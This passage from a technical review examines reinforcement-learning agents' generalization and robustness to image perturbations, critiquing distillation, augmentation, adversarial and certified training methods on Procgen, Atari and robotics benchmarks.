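L estimates the new policy's training return from the old policy's experience, D is the average distance between the two policies on training renderings, and max|r| is the largest absolute reward. The right-hand side rises as R falls. Xie and colleagues conclude that a policy generalizes better when it is more robust to irrelevant features.

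### What the bound adds

The coefficients are enormous. If A is the largest advantage in absolute value and σ is the most that the update changes the action probabilities in any state, measured by total variation distance, then

C₁ = [2A(1 − Z)/(1 − γ)] · [1 + 2γσ/(1 − γ)]².

Xie and colleagues train with γ = 0.999. If σ is 0.1, C₁ is about 8 × 10⁷ times A(1 − Z). With A = 1 and Z close to 0, an R of 0.001 then lowers the bound by 80,000. Returns lie between −1,000 and 1,000 when rewards are between −1 and 1, so the bound gives a direction but is too loose to provide a usable number.

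Even the direction is less informative than it looks, because the same proof gives a bound that does not contain R at all. The average return over all renderings can fall short of the training return by at most 2 max|r| (1 − Z)/(1 − γ), since only a share 1 − Z of the renderings is new. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a theorem. Combining it with the standard bound on the new policy's training return gives

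J_all ≥ L − C₃D − 2 max|r| (1 − Z)/(1 − γ),

where C₃ is no larger than C₀. The published bound has the same last term and subtracts the two R terms as well, so it is never tighter than this one. Lowering R merely brings it closer to a guarantee that holds for any R. That guarantee is itself empty when the training renderings are a tiny share of the total. With Z near 0, its last term is 2,000, the whole range of possible returns.

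The lemmas in the paper's appendix do support the intended claim if one applies them directly to a single policy under two renderings. In each state, switching the rendering changes the expected advantage by at most 2AR, and these changes add up over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. This gives

J_train − J_all ≤ 2A(1 − Z)R/(1 − γ).

The coefficient is now 2,000 instead of 80 million, and the possible loss vanishes as R goes to zero.

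Xie and colleagues describe their proof as the first of its kind, but two earlier papers contain similar results. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the difference between a policy's returns under two renderings by

2 max|r| · Kd/(1 − γ)²,

where d is the largest difference between the two images of any state and K is the most that the action probabilities can move per unit of difference. The constant is the same as in the corrected bound for perturbations by Andam and colleagues, because both proofs follow a policy that receives altered images of the true states. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related bound for shifts such as a change of camera angle. They also assume that no image can come from two different states. Without this condition,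 one image could call for two different actions, and no policy could act well under every rendering.

A small R is also a strong assumption, because R covers every rendering, including those the agent never trained on. A policy with a small R therefore already acts almost the same in unfamiliar artwork. The main thing left to explain is why training on some renderings would make R small on the others, and the bound does not explain this.

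On Procgen, R captures only part of the generalization problem, because new levels also differ in layout. A policy with R = 0 can still fail on a new layout, for example by jumping onto a saw.

The experiments by Slaoui and colleagues fit the theory better because they vary only colours. The researchers trained a DQN agent to balance a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) against a white background, and penalized any difference between the network's features for a frame and for a recoloured copy. The agent scored consistently well across half of all possible background colours. An agent trained directly on randomly coloured backgrounds learned more slowly, and its scores varied widely between colours. In a car-racing game with every colour allowed, PPO with random colours failed to learn, while agents with the penalty drove well on a wide range of backgrounds. A heavier penalty led to higher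 returns on those backgrounds.

### Two agents that correct each other

The penalty requires an experimenter to specify which changes are irrelevant. Xie and colleagues try to avoid this with mutual distillation, which other researchers first developed for image classifiers. Two PPO agents start from different random parameters and play separately. Each has the loss

L_i = L_PPO + α · KL(π_other ‖ π_i),

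and training minimizes the average of the two losses. The weight α is normally 1. Unlike in post-training distillation, both agents are still learning from reward, and each acts as the other's teacher.

Xie and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which an agent collects coins. In agent A's training data, the coin is always on the right when the background is red and on the left when it is cyan. A can therefore collect every coin by looking only at the background. In agent B's data, the coin can be on either side with either background, so B has to look for the coin.

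Suppose a frame from B's data has a red background and the coin on the left, and A moves right with probability 0.9 while B moves left with probability 0.9. The KL divergence is then 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. Training can reduce it by changing either agent. B would lose reward if it started to follow the background, but A can start to follow the coin without losing any, because that rule also works on all of A's own frames. The agents can therefore agree without losing reward only if both follow the coin.

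This works only if B's frames can change A's network. On A's own frames the two agents move in the same direction, so the KL term does not expose A's mistake. The published algorithm minimizes the combined loss of both agents, so the disagreement on B's frames can correct A.

The example also depends on the agents having different data. Xie and colleagues do not describe splitting the levels between agents in their Procgen experiments. If both agents train on the same levels, where a red background always means "go right", both can learn this shortcut and agree perfectly. Mutual distillation could still remove a shortcut that only one agent learned, for instance because of its random starting parameters. It is unclear how common such shortcuts are.

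### Results on Procgen

Xie and colleagues trained on 500 levels at the hard setting for 50 million steps, a quarter of the usual number, with three random seeds. They tested on the full range of levels. Mutual distillation improved the test return in all 16 games, most clearly in BigFish, Dodgeball and FruitBot.

They also tested the encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into features. They froze the encoders of trained agents and used PPO to train only a new linear layer on top, for one million steps. The table gives test returns for both experiments in four games.

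| Game | PPO | Mutual distillation | New layer on PPO's encoder | New layer on the mutual-distillation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.26 | 16.11 | 0.19 | 22.67 |
| Chaser | 0.92 | 5.66 | 2.57 | 6.22 |
| Dodgeball | −0.50 | 13.23 | 0.71 | 4.70 |
| FruitBot | 3.99 | 11.28 | −0.39 | 11.22 |

The new layers did far better on the encoders from mutual distillation, so much of the benefit lies in the features. In the terms of Hüyük and colleagues, mutual distillation seems to have improved recognition and not only decisions. This does not show that the better encoders had discarded irrelevant features, because they may instead have learned more of the relevant ones.

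PPO's scores make the comparison harder to interpret, because a return of 0.26 in BigFish or −0.50 in Dodgeball may mean that the agent had hardly learned to play. If so, mutual distillation could have raised the test return by helping the agent to learn, without reducing its generalization gap.

Two agents also use twice the resources of one, so as a control, Xie and colleagues doubled PPO's network size, batch size and total number of steps. It still did worse than mutual distillation on the test levels. In FruitBot, the doubled PPO agent almost caught up in training by the end but remained far behind in testing. This is the best evidence in the paper that mutual distillation improves generalization as well as learning.

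It does not establish that disagreement about irrelevant features is the reason. A KL penalty also discourages abrupt changes and overconfident actions, whatever the other agent has learned. One could test this by distilling an agent towards a slightly older copy of itself, which would share most of its shortcuts. If that helped just as much, the explanation illustrated by the coin example would be wrong.

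Raising the penalty strength α from 1 to 10 lowered returns in the four games, though they were still higher than PPO's. With another learning algorithm, Simple Policy Optimization, mutual distillation raised the test return from 1.04 to 4.62 in BigFish and from 6.06 to 8.65 in StarPilot. In FruitBot, the return fell from 2.28 to 1.13, although both figures varied by more than 1.

Xie and colleagues also measured robustness in the same kind of agents, which Lyle and colleagues had not done in their distillation experiments. They ran each trained agent for 100 steps and passed every frame through 100 random convolutional filters, which change the colours and textures. Each agent's score was the largest resulting change in its action probabilities. Mutual distillation reduced this score from about 10.8 to 0.94 in BossFight and from 16.51 to 1.00 in Chaser. Because the filters are random, the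 test does not show how the agents would fare against an attacker, although the paper calls the filtered frames adversarial samples.

The paper describes these scores as total variation distances, but a total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so at least PPO's scores must be something else, probably KL divergences. If 0.94 and 1.00 were total variation distances, they would be at or near the worst possible value.

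If they are KL divergences, we can infer little about R from them. By the inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2), a KL divergence of 0.94 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.69. A less confident policy can also have a lower KL divergence without choosing better actions.

Xie and colleagues do not examine whether the games that gained most in robustness also gained most in generalization. BossFight's robustness score improved more than tenfold, but it is not among the games they single out for better test returns.

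### Earlier peers, and peers that attack each other

Mutual distillation had already helped agents in tasks where irrelevant features were not the problem. In *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, Zhao and Hospedales (2020) trained pairs of PPO agents on five simulated robots, varying the wind, gravity, friction, and the robot's mass and starting position. In each round, each agent trained on its own experience in its own random combination of settings, with a KL penalty for differing from its peer. Each agent updated only its own network, so a shortcut like A's in the coin game could survive on a fixed set of data. But the agents kept receiving new settings, which would eventually expose such a shortcut.

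Each of the two peers collected 2,048 steps per round and the single PPO agent collected 4,096, so the comparison gave both methods the same amount of data. Averaged over eight seeds, the peers generally earned higher returns both in training and under new settings. The difference was clearest when training conditions varied a lot. As Zhao and Hospedales widened the range of training settings, PPO's return in a held-out setting fell rapidly beyond a certain point, while the peers' return stayed stable over a much wider range.

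Friction and mass are relevant features, since a heavier robot may have to move differently. R is not defined for changes in them, because the rules of motion change too. Zhao and Hospedales instead attribute the gain to more stable learning. A single policy trained on data from many settings gets conflicting updates, whereas each peer learns from one setting at a time and learns about the others through its partner. Procgen's 500 levels also differ greatly, so more stable learning could account for some of the gains there too.

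Xie and Zhang take almost the opposite approach to mutual distillation. In their framework, two agents try to disturb each other. Each agent consists of an encoder ψ and a policy network π that turns the encoder's features into actions. For a frame s from agent 1's data, the extra loss is

KL[π₁(ψ₁(s)) ‖ π₁(ψ₂(s))] − KL[π₂(ψ₂(s)) ‖ π₂(ψ₁(s))].

The first term trains agent 1 to act the same whether its features come from its own encoder or from agent 2's. The second trains both encoders so that agent 2's policy changes as much as possible when it receives agent 1's features. Agent 2's policy network stays frozen during this step, and then the agents swap roles. Xie and Zhang expect both policies to end up relying only on what matters for the game, again without an experimenter having to list the irrelevant features. However, the loss doesn't confine the disturbance to irrelevant features.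 The two encoders may also represent the same obstacle in different ways, in which case exchanging their features would scramble information the policy needs.

They tested the method on eight Procgen games at the hard setting, with 500 training levels and three seeds. Averaged over the whole of training, the two agents' test returns were 5.45 and 5.51, compared with 2.87 for PPO. These averages reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how good their final policies were. BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70 per cent of the improvement. The agents did worse than PPO in CaveFlyer and about as well as PPO in Dodgeball, where mutual distillation had helped so much. DAAC averaged 2.53, slightly below PPO, although it had clearly beaten PPO in Raileanu and Fergus's own Procgen experiments. Rankings on this benchmark evidently depend a lot on the training setup.

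Xie and Zhang did not test their agents on perturbed images, so the agents' higher returns do not show that the policies had become less sensitive to irrelevant features. They also report better performance on the training levels and did not compare their agents with a PPO agent that had twice the resources. BigFish and FruitBot are among the games in which mutual distillation helped most, and PPO's average test returns in them were only 0.49 and 1.04. In both, the second agent may mainly be helping the first to learn.

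## Students trained on altered observations

Mutual distillation gives an experimenter no control over which shortcuts the two agents correct in each other. If it is already clear which changes a policy should ignore, distillation can teach this directly. The teacher chooses its action from the clean observation, and the student has to choose the same action from an altered version. The loss is

L = average over o of D[π_T(·|o), π_S(·|ν(o))],

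where ν alters the observation and D measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's. Plain distillation is the special case in which ν changes nothing.

The alteration cannot spoil the training target, because the teacher never sees it. A student that matches its teacher on clean and altered frames also has to be consistent with itself:

TV(π_S(o), π_S(ν(o))) ≤ TV(π_S(o), π_T(o)) + TV(π_T(o), π_S(ν(o))).

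If both distances on the right are at most 0.05, the alteration shifts the student's action probabilities by at most 0.1. The left-hand side is the same distance that appears in the bound on lost return, so this kind of training directly targets the quantity that limits the loss. But it does so only for the alterations the student trains on, and the methods differ mainly in which alterations they use.

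### Random image changes

RL agents tend to learn badly from heavily distorted images, although image classifiers often benefit from them. *SECANT* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by training two networks. An expert first learns the task by RL with only random cropping, a mild change that usually helps it learn. A new student network then learns to copy the expert's actions while seeing heavily altered images. Each alteration is chosen at random from a pool: a patch of random colour, a random convolutional filter, a blend with an unrelated photograph (which makes up 40 to 80 per cent of the image), or a crop.

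The expert plays first to provide some data. The student then plays, and the expert supplies the right action for every state the student reaches. The table shows the four test beds and the average gain over the best earlier method.

| Test bed | Training conditions | Test conditions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (simulated robots) | Original colours and background | New colours, or a video as background | 26.5% more reward |
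| Robosuite (robot arms) | Clean table and objects | New textures | 337.8% more reward |
| CARLA (driving) | Clear noon | Five other kinds of weather | 47.7% more distance |
| iGibson (finding a lamp) | One room | 20 other rooms | 15.8 percentage points more successes |

The Robosuite figure is so large partly because the earlier methods failed. In one task, where two arms lift a pot, the student scored 610 and the best earlier method scored 62. Fan and colleagues count anything below 100 as a failure. The first three test beds change only the scene's appearance. The iGibson rooms also have new layouts and furniture, so they come closest to held-out levels. In the easier rooms, the student found the lamp in 57 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for its expert.

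The student performed slightly worse than its expert in familiar conditions. In CARLA at clear noon, the student drove 596 metres and the expert drove 684, although results varied by about 100 metres between runs. At sunset on a wet road, the student drove 397 metres and the expert drove 26.

These gains depended on the altered images. When Fan and colleagues gave the student only random cropping, it generalized poorly, as its expert had. Training a new network to copy a fixed teacher was therefore not enough, although Lyle and colleagues found that plain distillation helped in five Procgen games. An agent that learned by RL directly from heavily altered images did poorly even in its training environment.

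The student did worse in seven of eight tests when it trained at the same time as the expert than when it learned from the fixed targets of an already trained expert. When the task was to make a two-legged "cheetah" run, its return with new colours was 302 instead of 582. This fits the view that shifting targets harm a network, but the student also had a worse teacher for most of its training, because the expert was still learning.

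The next table shows how students trained on single alterations performed. The expert's scores are there for comparison.

| Alteration in the student's training | Walker, new colours | Walker, video background | Cheetah, new colours | Cheetah, video background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 191 | 244 | 100 | 102 |
| Gaussian noise | 770 | 488 | 373 | 196 |
| Random convolution | 866 | 531 | 318 | 229 |
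| Blend with a photograph | 756 | 759 | 222 | 309 |
| Mixture of alterations | 856 | 842 | 582 | 428 |

Training on noise alone quadrupled the walker's return with new colours, so resistance to one natural image change can carry over to a very different one. This is some of the best evidence that robustness to noise is linked to generalization to new appearances. But noise helped much less against video backgrounds, where blending with photographs worked best, and the four test beds do not include worst-case perturbations.

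### Postponing augmentation until the end

Ko and Ok (2021), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to PPO agents on Procgen. The agent learns from ordinary images for 20 million steps. Its policy π_old then becomes the teacher for a short final stage, which uses half a million stored steps and minimizes

L = KL[π_old(·|o) ‖ π_new(·|o)] + KL[π_old(·|o) ‖ π_new(·|ν(o))].

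The first term keeps the policy unchanged on clean images. Without it, the loss would only compare the new policy's responses to the two versions of an image, and a policy that always acts the same way could minimize it. Ko and Ok tried such a loss after PPO training, and it did much worse.

They also tested a plainly wrong alteration, replacing frames with a black image. Postponed distillation lowered the training score in Chaser only from 5.63 to 5.1, while DrAC, an earlier method that adds a consistency penalty during RL, lowered it to 1.49.

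Their version of Procgen separates artwork from layout, unlike the standard benchmark. Agents train on 200 levels, in most games with a single background. One test uses the same levels with new backgrounds, and another uses new levels with the old background. In the table, PPO's score is 1 in every column. The convolution results are averages over seven games and the cropping results over six.

| Alteration and timing | Training | New backgrounds | New levels |
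|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution, at the end | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Random convolution, throughout | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Random crop, at the end | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Random crop, throughout | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |

Random convolution doubled scores on new backgrounds but lowered them on new levels. Cropping during training greatly raised scores on new levels and slightly lowered them on new backgrounds. An agent can therefore become much less sensitive to irrelevant features without getting better at handling new layouts.

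The best time for augmentation depends on whether it helps the agent learn. In Chaser, cropping made training more effective, so delaying it lost part of the benefit. In Heist, cropping slightly disrupted training, and its effect faded quickly. When Ko and Ok cropped images only during the first 5 million of 25 million steps, performance on new levels stopped improving as soon as the cropping ended. Performance rose sharply when they cropped only during the last 5 million. They attribute this forgetting to the changing data and targets of RL, since image classifiers keep most of the benefit of early augmentation.

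Their full method therefore chooses an alteration, or none, during training based on the effect on recent returns, and distils with all the alterations at the end. In Heist, it raised the score on new backgrounds from 5.18 to 7.86 and on new levels from 4.13 to 5.74, without lowering the training score. The benefit was less consistent when agents had already trained with varied backgrounds. In that setting, postponed random convolution raised PPO's test score from 6.85 to 7.54 in Jumper but lowered it from 6.29 to 5.56 in Ninja.

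Unlike SECANT's student, the new policy starts from the teacher's parameters. Ko and Ok report in their main text that test performance often drops if it starts from random parameters instead, but they say in the appendix that the choice is not critical. In Jumper, Ninja and Climber, starting from random parameters after PPO changed the test score by less than 0.2. These results give little support to the idea that a fresh network is itself a major source of better generalization.

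### Why copying a policy is not a defence

Random alterations almost never point in the direction that harms a policy most, so training on them is not enough to resist an attacker. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues remark in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that distillation alone is not a defence. They distinguish their method from defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2016 and which Carlini and Wagner showed that same year does not work.

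Defensive distillation trains a classifier with a high softmax temperature τ, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The second network is then used at a temperature of 1. Because training divided its scores by τ, it has learned to produce very large ones. If τ is 100 and the winning class leads by 5 after the division, the lead at a temperature of 1 is 500, and the runner-up's probability is about e^(−500), which a computer normally rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss then vanishes too, so attacks such as FGSM cannot use it to choose which way to change each pixel.

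The defence fails because an attacker can divide the scores by τ again, which restores the gradient without changing which class scores highest. The defence also hardly changes the network's actual vulnerability. The estimated size of the smallest successful perturbation is m/Σ|gᵢ|, the margin divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies both the margin and the sum by 100, so the estimate stays the same.

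Ordinary policy distillation does not use this trick, and its students may really be smoother than their teachers but still be vulnerable to attack. For example, suppose that a worst-case change of 0.001 per pixel flips an Atari teacher's action, and that all 28,224 pixels have equal influence. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.168 then flips the action in 16 per cent of frames. If a student is twice as robust, so that flipping its action takes a change of 0.002 per pixel, the same noise does so in only 2.3 per cent of frames. An attacker who may change each pixel by 1/255, or 0.0039, can still flip both networks' actions every time.

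The remark by Fischer and colleagues is therefore compatible with Lyle and colleagues' finding that plain distillation made agents more consistent under random noise. But the remark is not an experimental result, because Fischer and colleagues' tables do not include a student without additional defences.

### Training the student on worst-case perturbations

Robust Student-DQN, the method of Fischer and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The network Q learns action values by the usual TD rule. The student S learns to copy Q's preferred action and also plays the game, so its choices determine which experience both networks learn from. For each state s, PGD searches for a perturbed version ŝ that makes S least likely to keep its own preferred action. The student then minimizes

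L = −ln π_S(a*|ŝ), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s, a).

A further term makes the student copy Q's estimate of the state's value.

Separating Q from the student matters because adversarial training can ruin a DQN agent's ability to learn. If Q trained on perturbed frames, its errors could enter the TD targets and spread to other states. Instead, Q trains normally, and only the student trains on perturbed frames. The student's targets still shift as Q learns, unlike in post-training distillation.

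Fischer and colleagues also use DiffAI to train a version whose robustness they can prove. DiffAI replaces each pixel with the range of values that an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range at every later point in the network. For example, if two inputs can each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must output a value between 0.2 and 0.8. If the preferred action's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of any other action, no perturbation within the limit can change the action. Training starts with an ordinary copying loss. Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, it gradually shifts to a loss based on these ranges, while the perturbation limit rises from 0 to one grey level.

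The table shows average scores over 15 games. Each arrow goes from the score on clean frames to the score under a four-step PGD attack limited to about one grey level. The last column gives the average perturbation size up to which the provably trained student's action cannot change.

| Game | DQN | Student, adversarial training | Student, provable training (clean score) | Certified size, in grey levels |
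|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 → 0.0 | 29.3 → 27.9 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| Bank Heist | 222 → 3 | 113 → 121 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.2 → −20.7 | 16.7 → 15.9 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.9 → −2.8 | 93.3 → 70.3 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 → 0 | 11,920 → 9,293 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

DQN's score collapsed under attack in every game, while the adversarially trained student kept most of its score. Raising the number of attack steps from 4 to 50 made little difference, except in Road Runner, where the student's score fell to 7,660.

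The loss in clean performance is harder to judge. In Bank Heist, the student's score was about half of DQN's, but the standard deviations were 165 and 239. Agents usually did well on one level and scored almost nothing on the next. With only 15 games each, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Another student, trained while an attacker also tampered with its observations, scored 239 in the same game.

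The certificates cover every perturbation within the limit, not only those that PGD finds. However, the sizes in the table are averages, so individual frames may fall below one grey level. A certificate guarantees only that the action stays the same, and that action may still be a poor one. In Pong, the certified student won by an average of 5 points, while DQN won by 20.

DQN's own certified sizes were at most 0.001 grey levels. It may also withstand larger changes, because the calculated ranges can be much wider than the true ones.

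### A wider gap and a smaller gradient

In *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020) train a robust student without showing it altered frames. They rely on the approximation behind the threshold m/Σ|gᵢ|, which implies that the student's gap between the teacher's action and the other actions on clean frames should be large and have a small gradient with respect to the pixels.

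Let p be the student's probability for the teacher's action a_T. The loss that widens the gap is

L_gap = −p^η · H_rest,

where η is a constant, set to 1/3, and H_rest is the entropy of the other actions' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. Minimizing L_gap raises p and spreads the remaining probability evenly. Suppose there are four actions and p is 0.6. If one rival has all of the remaining 0.4, the gap is 0.2. If three rivals share it equally, each has 0.133 and the gap is 0.467. With only two actions, the entropy would always be zero and the loss would teach nothing, but Atari games have at least three.

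The full loss adds a penalty on the input gradient:

L = L_gap + β ‖∂L_gap/∂s‖.

Qu and colleagues present a proof that minimizing both parts improves robustness. They ignore the curvature of the network, so the proof supports the design but does not guarantee that a trained student will resist a perturbation of a given size. When the weight β was too high, at 100, the penalty prevented the student from copying its teacher properly, and the student lost every point in Pong.

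The teachers were DQN agents with several later improvements. Each student was a new network that learned from 90,000 of its teacher's states, with another 10,000 for validation. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Game | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, ε = 1/255 | PGD, 50 steps, ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,617 | 1,621 | 1,606 |
| Boxing | 74.2 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
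| Pong | 20.7 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
| Road Runner | 29,252 | 32,076 | 30,622 |

The teachers' scores in Freeway and Road Runner fell almost to zero under the same attacks. The students also withstood FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map attack, which targets the most influential pixels. Training the students took 18 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 41 seconds for adversarial training with ten-step PGD. But in Boxing and Road Runner, the students earned less than their teachers did on clean frames.

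Qu and colleagues report that their students kept a larger share of their clean score than those of any earlier method. However, they miscopied one of the scores they compare against. They give Robust Student-DQN's score in Bank Heist under attack as 18.13, which is its score in Pong, and conclude that it kept 7.6 per cent of its clean score. Fischer and colleagues reported 190.67, which is 80 per cent of the clean score.

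More seriously, the new loss could reward the same effect that made defensive distillation look successful. If all the rival actions have equal scores and the student multiplies every score by ten, the probability gap grows and the gradient of the loss can shrink towards zero, but the perturbation needed to change the action stays the same. All three attacks rely on the student's gradients, so they could fail against such a network even if it were still vulnerable.

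Qu and colleagues argue that a wider gap makes hidden gradients less of a problem, and the drop to 17.1 in Pong suggests that PGD could still use some of the gradient information. But the argument would be more convincing if the gap were measured in scores instead of probabilities. Attacks that do not need the student's gradients, such as perturbations computed on the teacher or a learned adversary, would better test whether the students are really robust.

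### Smoothing the teacher

A student can also fail because its teacher reacts to differences that the student cannot see. This often happens in robotics, where the teacher may have a simulator's exact state while the student sees only camera images. If two states look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, no student can copy the teacher perfectly.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure this problem by the action-prediction error,

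error = average of [1 − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) π_T(a|s)],

where b(s) is the probability that the true state is s, given everything the student has observed. Suppose two states are equally likely. If the teacher goes left in one and right in the other, the error is 0.5. If it goes left in both, the error is 0, although the student still does not know which state it is in. The theory limits the student's lost return by twice the sum of these errors over the episode, plus a term for mistakes in estimating b.

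This suggests using a teacher that acts similarly in similar states. Song and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the teacher's motor commands while it learns. The noise makes its movements inexact, so it has to learn a way of moving that tolerates small errors, and they expect its actions to differ less between slightly different states. Smoothing the teacher's actions after training is another option, but its earlier actions might no longer suit the smoothed ones that follow.

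They trained teachers to make a simulated humanoid and dog walk, with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5. The students learned from the last three images and had to walk with a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise than this had lower action-prediction errors and produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

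The benefit disappeared when the students' environment had no motor noise. A simplified model in the same paper may explain why. Suppose the student's sensor is wrong with a small probability δ at each step. If the environment is deterministic, earlier observations usually reveal the true state, and the loss from copying an expert that sees this state stays roughly proportional to δ, however long the episode lasts. If the state changes at random, old observations may not help, and the gap between expert and student can grow with the number of steps. A smoother teacher is useful in the second case because the student remains uncertain about the true state throughout the episode.

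Song and colleagues call their experiments largely a proof of concept, and they did not test the students against attacks on their images. There is little reason to expect a smoother teacher to be enough to stop such attacks. A tiny worst-case perturbation leaves the true state unchanged, so even an abrupt teacher gives the same answer for the clean and perturbed frames. The student fails on the perturbed frame because of how its own network processes the image, and the other methods address this by training or penalizing the student itself.

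## Why training against perturbations can harm generalization

An agent that learns to ignore one kind of perturbation may perform no better on new levels and may become more sensitive to image changes it was not trained on. In the extreme case, a policy that always takes the same action is perfectly robust to perturbations.

Trained agents can also have only one of the two properties, robustness or generalization. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compared three agents on two Procgen games: PPO, PPO with the Radial penalty, and SortRL, a student that copies a PPO teacher and whose design limits how quickly its outputs can change with its input. The last column gives the return on held-out levels under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 5/255.

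| Game | Agent | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap | Held-out levels, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | PPO | 8.31 | 6.65 | 1.66 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun | PPO with Radial | 7.12 | 6.66 | 0.46 | 6.67 |
| CoinRun | SortRL | 8.40 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 7.20 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.69 | 4.22 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Jumper | PPO with Radial | 6.59 | 3.85 | 2.74 | 3.59 |
| Jumper | SortRL | 9.10 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

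In CoinRun, PPO keeps 80 per cent of its training return on held-out levels, but the attack then halves that return. In Jumper, the attack doesn't reduce SortRL's return, but SortRL earns only half of its training return on held-out levels. Its generalization gap in Jumper is the same as PPO's.

The Radial penalty cut the gap between training and held-out returns in CoinRun from 1.66 to 0.46, but only by lowering the return on training levels. The held-out return hardly changed. SortRL's held-out returns are only 1 to 1.5 standard errors higher than PPO's.

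### Image changes that need no attacker

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents on six natural image changes in five Atari games. The agents used Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate values. The changes were:

- brightness and contrast, which turn each pixel value s into αs + β
- blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood
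- artefacts from image compression
- a rotation of 1.4 to 5 degrees
- a shift of one or two pixels
- a change of perspective that moves the corners of the image by at most three pixels.

For comparison, Korkmaz used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action.

The largest change in any pixel is a poor measure of how different a rotated image looks, because a slight rotation can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white. Korkmaz instead used LPIPS, a distance that approximates human judgements of similarity. It passes both images through a network trained on another visual task and compares the activations in several layers:

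d(s, ŝ) = Σₗ average over positions of ‖cₗ ⊙ [yₗ(s) − yₗ(ŝ)]‖².

Here yₗ denotes the normalized activations in layer l, and cₗ denotes the weights on that layer's channels. The table gives the agent's average score over ten runs, with the LPIPS distance in brackets.

| Game | Carlini–Wagner attack | Rotation | Perspective | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 15 (0.066) | 2 (0.052), at 1.4° | 1 (0.040) | 17 (0.031) |
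| James Bond | 285 (0.262) | 190 (0.028), at 1.6° | 75 (0.012) | 45 (0.011) |
| Pong | −20.8 (0.613) | −20.6 (0.102), at 3° | −20.9 (0.014) | −21.0 (0.219) |
| Riverraid | 1,168 (0.271) | 873 (0.042), at 1.8° | 486 (0.042) | 744 (0.215) |
| Time Pilot | 4,090 (0.134) | 3,150 (0.102), at 5° | 3,550 (0.044) | 3,180 (0.105) |

Tilting the image by 1.4 degrees left the Bank Heist agent with a score of 2, compared with 15 under the attack. Its normal score was about 850, judging by most of the relative losses Korkmaz reports for this game, so both changes eliminated nearly all of its score. Nearly all the natural changes did at least as much damage as the attack, usually at a smaller perceptual distance from the original image. An exception was compression in Riverraid, which left a score of 2,589.

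These results do not show that a slight rotation is more harmful than a worst-case perturbation, because the Carlini–Wagner attack only has to change the agent's action, which may reduce its reward very little. By contrast, in tests by Nie and colleagues, PGD with a limit of 3/255 reduced an ordinary DQN agent's score in Bank Heist to 0. The more important finding is that an agent can fail without anyone computing a perturbation for it, for example because its camera is slightly tilted.

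Some of the changes are also less subtle than their LPIPS distances suggest. In Riverraid, the brightness and contrast setting changes each pixel value s, on a scale from 0 to 255, to 2.4s − 275, which turns every pixel below 115 black. Korkmaz set the strength of each change separately for each game, so the results do not show how often an arbitrary modest rotation or blur would ruin an agent's performance.

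### Certified agents under the same changes

Korkmaz then applied the same changes to two agents trained to resist attacks. One was SA-DDQN, a Double DQN agent trained with SA-Reg, and the other was trained with Radial. The table shows each agent's drop in score as a percentage of the difference between its normal score and the lowest possible score.

| Change | Bank Heist: ordinary | SA-DDQN | Radial | Pong: ordinary | SA-DDQN | Radial |
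|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97.1 | 88.1 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Compression | 98.4 | 96.0 | 100 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Blur | 98.3 | 0.3 | 98.5 | 100 | 80.5 | 90.1 |
| Rotation | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Shift | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These figures give little support to Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarial training makes agents more fragile. SA-DDQN lost more than the ordinary agent in four of the 12 comparisons, less in five and the same in three. Where either robust agent did worse, the difference was at most 3.8 percentage points. The only large difference favours SA-DDQN, which was hardly affected by blur in Bank Heist. But most of the changes were strong enough to ruin every agent's performance, so they could not show which agent was the most fragile.

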